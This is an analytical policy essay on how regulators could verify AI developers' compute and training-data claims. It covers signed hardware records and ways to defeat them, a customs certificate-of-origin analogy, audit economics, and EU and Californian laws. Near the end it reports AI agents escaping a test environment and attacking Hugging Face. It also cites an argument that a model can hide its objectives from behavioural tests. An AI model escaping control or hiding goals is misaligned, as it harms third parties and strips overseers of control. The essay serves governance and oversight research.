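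Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing such a proof for backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust the weights, in the arithmetic that chips actually use. Nobody has yet done this even for a language model with a million parameters, and M has 100,000 times as many. The team accepts that it would have to redesign the system if this failed. The proposal also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, training across several data centres, or post-training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored answers. D's hidden run could easily be reinforcement learning.

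*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes software that a developer wraps around its ordinary training step. The software sends the certificate to the verifier during training because the certificate is too large to keep on the training machines. Sending it then could also help B, since D would find it harder to rewrite a history that B already holds.

### Showing that no run is missing

D could attach a flawless signed record for M's 30-day run and nothing for the ten days of post-training. B can check for this by comparing the hash of the final weights in the record with the hash of the weights D sells. If they differ, something changed M after the recorded run, and D has to explain what. This check detects unrecorded training of M itself, but not the operations that generated M's training examples. Those operations made up most of the hidden run, and D could have performed them on other chips.

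To find such work, B needs a way to tell whether D has withheld any certificates. Baker and colleagues describe four.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Secure storage | Each chip keeps a permanent count of the certificates it has produced. B asks for a signed copy of the count, with a fresh random number so that D can't send an old one. |
| Secure memory | The chips stay switched on and keep the certificates in memory. They also record how long they have been running, so B can detect a restart. |
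| Compute accounting | Each certificate includes the chip-hours that the job used. B adds these up and compares the sum with what the cluster could have done. |
| Offline licensing | Each chip slows down or stops unless B confirms that it has received the chip's latest certificates. |

Compute accounting is the most useful of these for a cluster like D's because it can also expose work that produced no certificate. The hidden run took 2.4 million chip-hours, or 2.7 percent of the cluster's annual capacity. If D's certificates cover 95 percent of the year's chip-hours, the remaining 5 percent could hold the hidden run almost twice. D would have to show that the chips were broken, idle or switched off for nearly all of the missing time.

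Signed records make this level of precision conceivable, because the software counts chip-hours as it runs. Without them, B has to work from outside measurements, and Baker and colleagues propose three ways to do so.

One is to assume that D's declared work ran efficiently. B divides the declared operations by the number a chip could perform in an hour at the best realistic utilisation:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

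For M, the peak is 3.6×10^18 FLOP per chip-hour. If B assumes 50 percent utilisation, the declared 9×10^24 FLOP account for 5 million chip-hours, but the run took 7.2 million. The 2.2 million difference is almost as large as the hidden run, even though D did nothing wrong and only achieved 35 percent utilisation. B could assume a lower utilisation, but a dishonest D could then run its chips more efficiently than it claimed and use the spare hours for something else.

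B could also measure the chips' electricity use and convert it into operations, but the result would include any recomputation. Or B could compare power use over time with what it would expect from the declared job. That might reveal a training run during hours that D described as idle, but text generation would be as hard to classify as it is from a cloud provider's data.

Baker and colleagues think that outside measurements suit rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm. These measurements are a poor fit for M because it is so close to the threshold.

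### Trust in the chip and in what went into it

B accepts a chip's signature because the manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, has certified the chip's key. A manufacturer that made a mistake, lost control of its keys or helped a customer cheat could therefore undermine every record its chips sign. For a regulator checking an ordinary company this risk is probably tolerable, because the manufacturer would be risking its whole business to help one customer lie. The risk is greater when a developer designs its own chips, as Google does, and greater still between rival states. For those cases Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of chips and comparing them with the published design. Alternatively, both sides could vet separate devices that record the traffic between chips. Such a device could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to keep only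 a sample of the traffic.

Physical attacks are the more immediate worry, because a dishonest developer may own the machines and have months to work on them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version of the TPM, despite its high security certification. Baker and colleagues also cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind. *PAL\*M* lists a later attack, TEE.fail, that breaks secure processors through their connection to memory. Anyone who extracts a signing key can sign a record of a run that never took place, so an authority needs a way to cancel the keys of compromised chips.

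Ansari argues that chips don't have to be impossible to break into, as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find. This seems the right standard for a regulator, and rented chips meet it more easily because D can't open the servers without the cloud provider's help. If D owns the cluster, B would need inspections or cameras before it could rely on the signatures.

Many existing chips can't produce these records. Older ones lack the security features, and owners can often switch secure boot off on newer ones. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with a software update, but not flaws in the circuits. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. Ansari writes that chips that count their own operations still need basic research and development. He cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years,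 and that it would take another four years before enough data centres have them. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak against a developer that wants to cheat. No chip can sign a record of training that has already finished, so none of this helps with M.

The remaining problem is that D can feed misleading inputs to even a perfectly secure machine. Mithril Security's product page for AICert advertises the tool as a way to prove that a developer used no copyrighted data. The tool's documentation supports a narrower claim, that AICert links the weights to particular files, which someone still has to inspect. If D labelled the 200,000 books as part of a web crawl, AICert would still sign their hash.

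The same is true of the starting model. If D fine-tuned F's model on a secure server and claimed that the starting weights were its own earlier work, the record would contain a correct hash of those weights. D could change a single weight beforehand so that the hash matched no published model. To detect this, B would have to obtain the starting weights and compare them with F's, or insist on signed records of every earlier training run, back to the random initial weights.

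## How customs authorities check certificates of origin

Without signed records from D's chips, the authority in B has to judge M largely on a foreign company's signed statement about how it made a product. Customs authorities have worked with such statements for decades. Countries that sign a trade agreement charge a lower duty on each other's goods. To get this lower duty, called a preference, the importer shows a certificate of origin stating that the goods come from the partner country. Customs officers check some certificates at random and others on suspicion. They send doubtful ones back to the authority that issued them and rely on foreign officials to investigate. No AI authority appears to have adopted this system, so it serves here only as a comparison.

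### What makes a rice cooker Vietnamese

Suppose a factory in Vietnam sells 2,000 rice cookers to a shop chain in Indonesia for $50 each. Both countries belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose Trade in Goods Agreement of 2009 removes most duties between members. If Indonesia's normal duty on rice cookers is 10 percent, the chain saves $10,000 by proving that the shipment comes from ASEAN.

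The factory may use some parts from elsewhere. Under the agreement's general rule, a product qualifies if at least 40 percent of its value comes from the region:

regional value = (export price − cost of parts from outside ASEAN) ÷ export price

This example assumes the factory relies on the value test, though a product can also qualify if the factory turns foreign parts into a sufficiently different kind of good. If the outside parts cost $28 a cooker, the regional value is 44 percent and the cookers qualify. If the parts actually cost $31, it is 38 percent and they don't. The certificate for M has the same weakness, because a small error in one input can change the result.

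### From the certificate to the decision

Before the cookers leave, the factory applies for a certificate, Form D, from Vietnam's issuing authority, which is part of the trade ministry. The authority examines the application and endorses the form. The shop chain then presents the form to Indonesian customs with the import declaration.

At the border, officers can compare the certificate with the invoice and shipping papers, open the container and count the cookers. *Reimagining controls on preferential origin*, an article in the World Customs Journal, explains that they have too little time and too few documents to do much more than check whether the certificate is authentic. They generally can't tell whether the stated origin is correct, so customs authorities usually verify the origin after releasing the goods, when they can see the company's records.

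Customs officers are supposed to overlook trivial mistakes on a certificate of origin. ASEAN's *Matrix of ROO Implementation Issues* (2021) records that officials agreed not to delay the lower duty or request a verification because of a handwritten tick, or a cross instead of a tick.

Suppose an Indonesian officer learns that the price of an imported part in the cookers has risen sharply. Indonesia can ask Vietnam's issuing authority for a retroactive check, which is a check of a certificate already issued. Under the 2009 agreement, Indonesia may do this at random, or when it has reasonable doubt about the authenticity of the document or the accuracy of the information on origin. India's rules for its own agreement with ASEAN, which appear in Indian Kanoon's *Section 16(a) in The Customs Tariff* (2009), use almost the same wording. Neither text includes completeness, but the accuracy ground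 covers it, because if the factory leaves a foreign part out of its costs, the regional value is wrong and so the certificate is inaccurate.

Indonesia sends the certificate back with its request. Unless it chose the shipment at random, it must also give its reasons and any information suggesting that the certificate is wrong. Vietnam's authority must reply within 90 days of receiving the request. It checks the factory's cost statement against costs and prices in the six months before export. That period matters here because the part's price may have risen only after the factory bought its stock.

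Meanwhile, Indonesia may suspend the lower duty. It may still release the cookers to the shop chain unless it suspects fraud or their import is banned, and it may require safeguards such as a $10,000 deposit. The chain can then sell the cookers while officials in the two countries are still disputing their origin.

Vietnam's authority sends back its findings, but Indonesia decides whether the cookers qualify. The two countries should finish the process, including notice of the decision, within 180 days. If Indonesia isn't satisfied, it may in exceptional circumstances ask to visit the factory. It needs the factory's written consent, and if it hasn't received this within 30 days, it may refuse the lower duty. A visit can add up to another 180 days, so a contested case can last about a year.

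If the cookers pass, Indonesia restores the lower duty. If Indonesia rejects the certificate, it marks the rejection on the form and returns it, with reasons, to the issuing authority within 60 days.

The retroactive-check rule doesn't appear to specify what happens if Vietnam never answers. In practice the importer bears the risk, because Indonesia can keep the lower duty suspended and makes the final decision.

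These rules will soon change. The Centre for International Law's *2025 Second Protocol to Amend the ASEAN Trade in Goods Agreement* (2025) lists replacements for both the rules of origin and the certification procedures. ASEAN planned to bring the new text into force in mid-2027, but ministers now hope to do so by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *ASEAN aims to bring upgraded goods trade pact into force by end-2026* (2026). Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, wrote *ASEAN Trade Framework Modernization* (2025) before ASEAN had published the full text. JETRO expects electronic certificates to become compulsory except when the system fails, and importers to be able to claim a refund if customs first refused the lower duty. Refunds would make documentation errors less costly for honest companies.

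### Who questions the producer

In ASEAN's procedure, the importing country normally uses indirect verification, in which it questions the factory through the exporting country's authority. In direct verification, the importing country's officials question the company themselves.

The EU mainly uses the indirect method, which it calls administrative cooperation. Under the usual terms of its trade agreements, an EU customs office that doubts a certificate returns it to customs in the exporting country, which can demand evidence from the exporter and inspect its accounts. If the doubt was reasonable and no answer arrives within ten months, or the answer doesn't settle the origin of the goods, the EU office must refuse the lower duty except in exceptional circumstances. This rule doesn't cover requests made at random, so exporters don't automatically lose the lower duty if their customs authority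 ignores one. Courts have had to decide how far the exporting country's findings bind the importing country.

The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) uses the direct method, under Article 5.9. The importer, exporter or producer signs the certificate, so there is no issuing authority to send it back to. According to JD Supra's *Origin Verification Procedures*, US customs officials can send written questions to any of the three. They can also visit the exporter or producer, ask for documents and watch the production process.

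A company has 30 days to answer a questionnaire and 30 days to accept or refuse a visit, according to Mondaq's *Origin Verification Procedures Under the USMCA*. Before refusing the lower duty, the authority may warn the company in a second questionnaire, which gives the company a chance to correct a misunderstanding.

US regulations, as published online in the eCFR, also require the notice of a visit to identify the goods, the specific issue the officials want to resolve, the legal authority for the visit, and the officials who will come. The notice must also ask for the company's written consent. A Mexican factory can refuse the visit, but the United States can then deny the lower duty. The factory's customer loses money if the factory doesn't cooperate, so American officials don't need the power to search premises in Mexico.

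ArentFox Schiff's *Origin Verification Procedures* lists records that help a company through such a check, including flow charts of the manufacturing process, a bill of materials with the origin and cost of each material, and affidavits from suppliers. Rules on Global Affairs Canada's website require companies to open their records to the visiting officers. If a company hasn't kept its records according to accepted accounting principles, the officers must raise this with the company in writing.

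| | ASEAN, 2009 agreement | EU, usual terms | USMCA, Article 5.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates the producer | Exporting country's issuing authority; importing country may visit in exceptional cases | Exporting country's customs | Importing country's customs |
| Time to answer | 90 days for the authority | Ten months for the authority | 30 days for the company |
| Result of silence | No explicit rule; duty relief can stay suspended | Refusal, if the request rested on reasonable doubt | Importing country may refuse |

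In indirect verification, the exporting country's officials can compel the exporter to answer and can read its books in their own language, and its trade secrets stay in the country. But they gain nothing by finding a false certificate, because the unpaid duty is owed to another country and the exporter is a domestic company. In direct verification, the importing country's officials do not have this conflict of interest, but they need the exporter's consent and see its costs and suppliers.

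### Exporters that certify their own goods

Getting a government office to endorse a certificate for every shipment takes time and money. According to *Reimagining controls on preferential origin*, the fee can reach $50 a certificate, and exporters in one British study reported saving 20 to 30 minutes a shipment when they could certify origin themselves. The World Customs Organization, the international body for customs authorities, therefore encourages self-certification, in which a company declares the origin of its goods without an official endorsement. A 2024 study by the organization found that 62 member states used it.

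The EU's Registered Exporter system is a large scheme in which exporters certify the origin of their own goods. An exporter registers once in a database, then puts a statement of origin on its invoices. It must keep the supporting documents and show them to customs in its own country on request, and it can lose its registration if it misuses the system. Exporters don't need to register for small shipments, usually those worth up to €6,000. Since 2020, ASEAN has had a narrower scheme in which governments approve individual exporters to declare origin themselves.

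In other systems the importer makes the claim. Under the EU's agreement with Japan, an importer can rely on its own knowledge of the goods if it holds the producer's records. The article points out that an importer usually doesn't know how its supplier made the goods, yet is fully liable if the claim is false. Under traditional certificates, too, the importer is liable for mistakes the exporter makes on the form. A contractor that sells an AI system to the US government is in a similar position when it passes on a model developer's statement about foreign influence. The article recommends that exporters and importers share the responsibility.

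The East African Community has allowed self-certification in principle since 2015, but its members haven't put it into practice, mainly because they fear fraud and lost revenue. Several World Customs Organization studies also conclude that self-certification increases the risk of fraud. The article proposes checking riskier companies more often, such as those that have broken the rules before or that assemble products from parts made in many countries.

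Some of these checks follow a single shipment through the company's purchasing, production and sales records. Others, called systems-based audits, test whether the company's internal controls would catch a wrong declaration. An AI authority could do both by recalculating M's compute and examining how D decides which training runs to count. Examining D's process would also help the authority check D's next model, and it might catch a run that D's staff left out by mistake.

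### What auditors found

Customs checks often work less well than the rules suggest. The European Court of Auditors (2014) found that EU countries had let in goods at preferential rates without the necessary evidence of origin, and had lost revenue as a result. The law firm Pinsent Masons summarises the findings for three countries. The auditors called part of Germany's system for choosing which imports to check "time-consuming, complex and burdensome". France's system did not prioritise origin. The United Kingdom rarely checked certificates and accepted copies, although only originals can fully establish authenticity.

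The auditors also estimated the lost revenue by extrapolating from errors in a sample of imports from 2009. The evidence is old and covers only three countries, but all three were wealthy, with large customs services and clear rules. Some of the failures came before any foreign authority was involved. An importing country that barely checks certificates will send few back, however well the cooperation procedure works.

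Three years later the auditors again found that countries were not applying customs controls effectively. EU Reporter's *Weaknesses and loopholes in #EUCustoms controls, say EU Auditors* (2017) mentions declaring a false country of origin as one way to evade duty, alongside undervaluing goods and putting them in the wrong tariff category.

There seems to be no public count of how often foreign authorities fail to answer requests, although the EU's ten-month rule suggests that governments expected some to go unanswered. An AI authority that adopted this system should publish how many requests it sends, how many are answered late or not at all, and how many certificates turn out to be wrong.

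### What is different about an AI model

Inspectors would read a company's accounts in much the same way for both products. They can't tell from a rice cooker what its parts cost, or from M's weights how many operations produced them. But customs officers can also open a cooker, read the maker's name on the heating element and look for it in the bill of materials. M has no labelled parts, and its weights retain little trace of how D made it, apart from a resemblance to any base model D started from.

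The factory in Vietnam is probably still making rice cookers, so an inspector can watch the production line to see which parts the workers use. D's training run is over, so an inspector would find the same chips running another job and would have to rely on logs and saved copies of the model. An AI scheme that copied the customs rules on record-keeping would therefore have to specify before training which records to keep.

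A shipment also passes through customs at a particular time and place, where officers can demand a document or a deposit. M may never pass such a point, because customers in B might use it on servers in A or download the weights from a website. B can't get back every copy of downloaded weights. Releasing the cookers during an investigation is a small risk because the importer can pay the missing duty later, but a deposit would not undo the release of a dangerous model.

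Every exact copy of M has the same training history, so B could check M once and use a hash of the weights to recognise later copies. Each container of rice cookers needs its own claim of origin, because its parts may differ from those in the last one. A thorough check is therefore easier to justify for a model than for a single container. If D or a customer trains M further, B would need to check the new version separately.

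When customs authorities can't establish whether a certificate is accurate, they can charge the normal duty without proving that the factory lied. B could similarly treat M as above the compute threshold until D provides adequate evidence that it is below. This would give D a reason to answer quickly, but it would burden an honest developer more than a refundable deposit would, since D would have to carry out safety evaluations and other work that the rules might not require of it.

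Indirect verification would also require A to have an authority with the power to demand D's training records and the expertise to understand them. Most countries have customs offices that can audit a factory's costs, but few have an equivalent for AI training. A might also be reluctant to find fault with D if it regards D as a national champion. Direct verification would avoid both problems, but B's officials would need to see training data, code or weights that are far more valuable than a list of rice-cooker parts, and D could reasonably refuse. ASEAN's combination of the two methods seems the better starting point for AI. A's authority would investigate first, B could request a visit if it found the answer inadequate, and B would make the final decision.

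## Random and for-cause audits of developers

Customs officers check some certificates at random and others because something looks wrong. An authority that checks AI developers could do the same, and a few governments now have some of the powers it would need. In an audit, the authority, or an auditor working for it, examines the records behind a certificate, such as D's job schedules, training logs and invoices. The authority picks D by chance for a random audit, and starts a for-cause audit when something specific suggests that D's certificate is wrong.

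Random audits mainly deter false certificates, because D has to decide what to certify before it knows whether it will be audited. For-cause audits start from evidence, so each one is more likely to find a false certificate, but they rarely threaten a developer that leaves no evidence outside its own files. For example, if D omits the ten-day post-training run, its two compute estimates still look normal. Unless an employee reports the omission, B would probably see D's logs only through a random audit.

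B can also use random audits to estimate how common false certificates are. Suppose B audits ten developers picked by chance and finds nothing wrong. Even if its audits never miss anything, as many as 26 percent of all certificates could still be false, because at that rate ten clean audits would happen about one time in twenty. After 100 clean audits, the limit falls to about 3 percent. B can't get this estimate from for-cause audits, since the developers it suspects aren't typical.

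### When random audits deter

A developer that cares only about money will certify honestly if

audit rate × detection rate × penalty > gain

The audit rate is the chance that B audits a certificate, and the detection rate is the chance that an audit of a false certificate exposes it. Suppose B audits 10 percent of certificates a year, its audits expose half of the false certificates they check, and the fine is €600 million, the most the EU AI Act allows for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. A false certificate then costs D an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × €600 million = €30 million, so the audits deter D only if it would gain less than that by lying.

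D also has a good chance of going undetected for years. B has a 5 percent chance of catching a false certificate, so if D files one every year, the chance that B catches at least one within three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. Within ten years, it is about 40 percent.

The gain could easily exceed €30 million. If staying under the compute threshold saves D €10 million on safety evaluations and lets it release M a month earlier, which is worth another €50 million, D gains €60 million. For the expected fine even to match that, B would have to audit a fifth of all certificates or catch every false one it audits. B can't raise the fine because the law caps it.

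The cap also makes the same audits much weaker against small companies. A developer with a turnover below €500 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, so B's audits would deter cheating that gains it up to €750,000. At €2 per chip-hour, M's main training run cost about €14 million, roughly the same as the largest possible fine.

The detection rate is the least certain of these numbers, and it depends on what is false in the certificate. An audit would nearly always catch a developer that used the wrong peak speed for its chips, but it might catch a well-hidden training run only one time in twenty. At that detection rate, B's audits would deter a false certificate only if the developer stood to gain less than €3 million from it. Auditing every developer every year would raise that limit to €30 million, at ten times the cost. B might do better to spend the money on evidence that makes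 each audit more effective, such as meter readings or signed hardware records.

B can also make each audit more effective by covering older certificates. If every audit covers the last three years, each certificate has three chances of being audited, and B's chance of catching a false one rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent. If B can fine D separately for each false certificate, the largest gain from a false certificate that the audits can deter then rises to more than €80 million. D would have to keep its records for three years, and each audit would take longer.

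B can also audit some developers more often than others. Suppose it oversees 100 developers, ten of which certify totals just under the threshold, and can do ten audits a year. It could draw five of the companies it audits from those ten and five from the other 90. The audits would then deter lies that gain a developer up to €150 million near the threshold and up to about €17 million elsewhere. B should leave every developer some chance of an audit, because one that certifies a very low figure may have understated its total by more. It should also make the draw after developers have filed, and put last year's audited companies back in the pool, so that no developer can predict a year without an audit.

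The formula doesn't reflect that courts and regulators often impose less than the maximum fine, or that a developer caught lying may also lose customers. It also leaves out honest mistakes, such as omitting the operations used to generate discarded training samples. Audits can find these mistakes but can't deter them.

### Sampling records during an audit

An auditor can't read all of D's records. Suppose the log of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to the chips, has 200,000 entries for the year, and D has falsified 1 percent of them. Each randomly chosen entry has a 0.99 chance of being accurate, so the chance that 300 of them are all accurate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A random sample of 300 entries therefore has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false entry.

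The number of entries an auditor must sample hardly depends on the total. The auditor divides 3 by the share of false entries it wants to be able to detect, which gives 300 for 1 percent and 3,000 for 0.1 percent. It must also be able to recognise a false entry, for instance by comparing it with the chips' activity counters. If it recognises only half of the false entries, it needs to sample 600 instead of 300 to detect a 1 percent share.

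This method fails if the hidden run left no record. D can delete the scheduler's entries for the ten days of post-training without altering any others. The auditor could then check every remaining entry and find them all accurate, because the hidden run is no longer on the list.

The auditor would do better to sample hours instead of records. The hidden run occupied the cluster for ten days, or 2.7 percent of the year, so 110 randomly chosen hours would include at least one hour of the run with 95 percent probability. For each sampled hour, the auditor asks D what the chips were doing and compares the answer with the electricity meter's readings. If the meter shows the cluster at full power while the schedule is empty, D has to explain the difference.

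D could avoid an empty schedule by replacing the entries with invented experiments, but it would have to invent data, code and results for them, and an auditor can test those. Sampling hours covers only the machines B knows about, so it would miss a run on chips D rented elsewhere.

### What gives an authority cause

B can find grounds for a for-cause audit in its own calculations or hear about a problem from somebody else.

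| Trigger | How it might arise for M | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that disagree | M performs like models trained with ten times its certified compute | A good method produces the same discrepancy |
| Whistleblower | An engineer reports the missing run | Somebody has to risk a career |
| Incident | An attack or leak exposes a model that D never mentioned | Most false certificates cause no incident |
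| Complaint | A publisher finds that M recites its books | The complainant may be wrong, or a competitor |
| Expert alert | Outside scientists conclude that M probably crossed the threshold | They may have only public information |

None of these proves that a certificate is false, as the mistaken accusation against Upstage showed. B should therefore require much less evidence to ask a question than to demand records, and even more evidence to send inspectors or impose a fine. An honest developer can often settle the matter by answering the question.

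Incidents can expose models that have no certificate. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face. The agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). An authority that checks only the certificates of models on sale would have no record of such a model.

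### Whistleblowers

An employee is the most likely source of evidence about a run that D deleted from its records. Wasil and colleagues describe how the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In 2016, three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards.

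A similar reward on a €600 million fine would be at least €60 million, enough to compensate most engineers for the end of their careers. The reward would also strengthen deterrence. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that one of D's staff reports a false certificate. Together with B's random audits, that raises D's chance of exposure from 5 to about 33 percent, and B then deters gains of up to €200 million. D could reduce the risk by telling very few people, although it is hard to limit knowledge of a post-training run on 10,000 chips to a handful of staff. A determined cheat might also stop employees from contacting the authority. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person, which would give every employee a chance to speak without having to contact the authority first.

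California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the largest AI models, lets some AI whistleblowers sue an employer that retaliates against them. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harms above fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who knew only that D had left a training run out of its compute total might struggle to show a catastrophic risk, and would probably have to rely on general whistleblower law.

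Outside evaluators have no protection under SB 53. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that legislators cut their protection from the bill at the last minute and that non-disclosure agreements can prevent them from going to a regulator. This is a serious gap for audits, since an evaluator may be the only person outside the developer who has seen its records. Any certificate scheme should make such agreements unenforceable against reports to the authority. The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers current staff, former employees and contractors, but doesn't require governments to pay rewards.

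### The European Commission's powers

The EU has the strongest powers in force for checking compute and data claims. The Commission exercises them through the AI Office and has been able to fine model developers since August 2026.

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. On the second ground, the panel could send an alert about M's compute without any sign that M is dangerous. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

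Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to provide its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false answer. If D sold M in the EU, the Office could use this article to ask for scheduler logs, invoices and the inputs to both compute formulas. The article doesn't require suspicion, so the Office could apparently send requests to randomly chosen developers, but there is no public sign that it does. Many of its first requests, in August 2026, went to companies that had published no training summary, an omission anyone could see.

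If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model. The Office can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. This access would help the Office check data and origin, by testing whether M reproduces passages from the missing books or whether its outputs resemble those of F's model, but for the compute total the Office would still depend on the documents it gets under Article 91.

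As adopted in 2024, these articles don't mention searching a developer's premises. Article 91 is also addressed to the model's provider, so the Office has no obvious way to demand records from D's cloud company. The articles cover a model's origin only where it affects a duty. For example, the Office would need to know about F's model to work out whether D had modified it using more than a third of the compute used to train it, but the Act doesn't require a model to come from any particular country.

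Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer only if it shows that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is the same for breaking the rules, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to the model. A developer that has already hidden a run therefore doesn't face a higher maximum for lying about it, although the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The developer might reasonably decide to keep lying. A lower fine for developers that correct a certificate before an audit begins would give it a reason to stop.

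### What American state laws allow

Most US rules that could support an audit come from the states, and they focus on safety practices. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the main run (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). M's true total of 1.2×10^25 is far below that threshold. Most of the law's duties fall on developers whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state.

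National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the duties the law imposes, which don't include reporting a compute total. The total matters only for determining which developers the law covers, so a developer could escape the whole law by understating its compute, without filing a false certificate. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about compliance. With a 5 percent chance of being caught, that penalty would deter a company from lying only if it stood to gain less than $50,000.

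California's SB 53 doesn't require audits. An earlier bill, SB 1047, included annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that the legislature left the audits out of SB 53. The advocacy group ARI says in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. California can therefore investigate for cause but has no random audits.

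*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, takes a more favourable view of the same design. It describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The report argues that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait. It calls the law a first step and concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Both accounts identify verification as the weak part, but they differ on whether a law that mostly collects disclosures is worth having in the meantime. The Carnegie argument is reasonable for safety practices, which nobody yet knows how to standardise. It is less persuasive for training compute, where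 a regulator can already define what to count.

SB 813, one of two audit laws California added in September 2026, directs a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must publish the criteria by January 2028, along with procedures for suspending verifiers that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire a verifier. A developer may still want to, because an audit that followed one of the law's standards counts as relevant evidence, though not conclusive proof, in a lawsuit over harm from its model.

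The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, auditors must register before selling a covered audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the official digest, explains that auditors must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. The law covers audits of a company's internal controls for complying with state law. That could include audits of the training data documentation that California requires under AB 2013, so AB 1405 may be the only state audit law that applies to claims about training data.

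New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in all three states as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Law | What it lets an authority or auditor check | Compute, data or origin? | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 90–92 and 101 | Developers' documents and the models themselves | Compute and data; origin where it affects a duty | In force |
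| California SB 53 | Large developers' compliance with their safety plans | Compute only decides who is covered | In force |
| California SB 813 | Risks of AI systems, if the developer agrees | Not directly | Passed; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Internal controls for complying with state law | Possibly data | Passed; registry due by January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Apparently safety only | Takes effect January 2027 |
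| Illinois SB 315 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Apparently safety only | Enacted |

The states have chosen to audit claims that are harder to verify than those about training compute, training data and model origin. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of a model's behaviour can't show that it has no hidden objectives, because a model that hides them well passes the same tests as one that has none. They put SB 53 in their most severe category for the gap between what a law assumes can be verified and the access that independent verifiers get. Claims about compute, data and origin concern past events, which usually leave logs, invoices or weights that resemble the original model's. If a state registered auditors for these claims, they would have a fair chance of checking them well.

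California may go further. In November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that include mandatory independent testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would also require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This is different from a model's training compute, but an auditor would need many of the same logs to check it. The recommendations need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act on them in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

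### A for-cause inquiry in California

California's response to the Hugging Face attack shows how slowly a for-cause inquiry can move. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026, two months after the attack. He subpoenaed OpenAI later that month and sued on 16 November. The Vanguard USA reports that the claims rest on public nuisance and unfair competition law, and that no court has tested them.

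In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the inquiry by supplying little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta's office says OpenAI lost control of agents during testing at least 80 times and hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and published both a technical report and an independent one (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

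The dispute concerns safety, but a for-cause audit of M's compute could stall in the same way. D could send B its public documents and a few redacted logs, and B would have to go to court for the rest while customers kept using M. B could avoid this by treating M as above the threshold until D produces the full logs, much as customs authorities withhold the lower duty.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on D for money or access has a reason to be lenient. After the Hugging Face attack, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. Stan reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the work, and analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as the attackers.

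The credits don't show that METR softened its findings. But Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' report on the Newsom recommendations.

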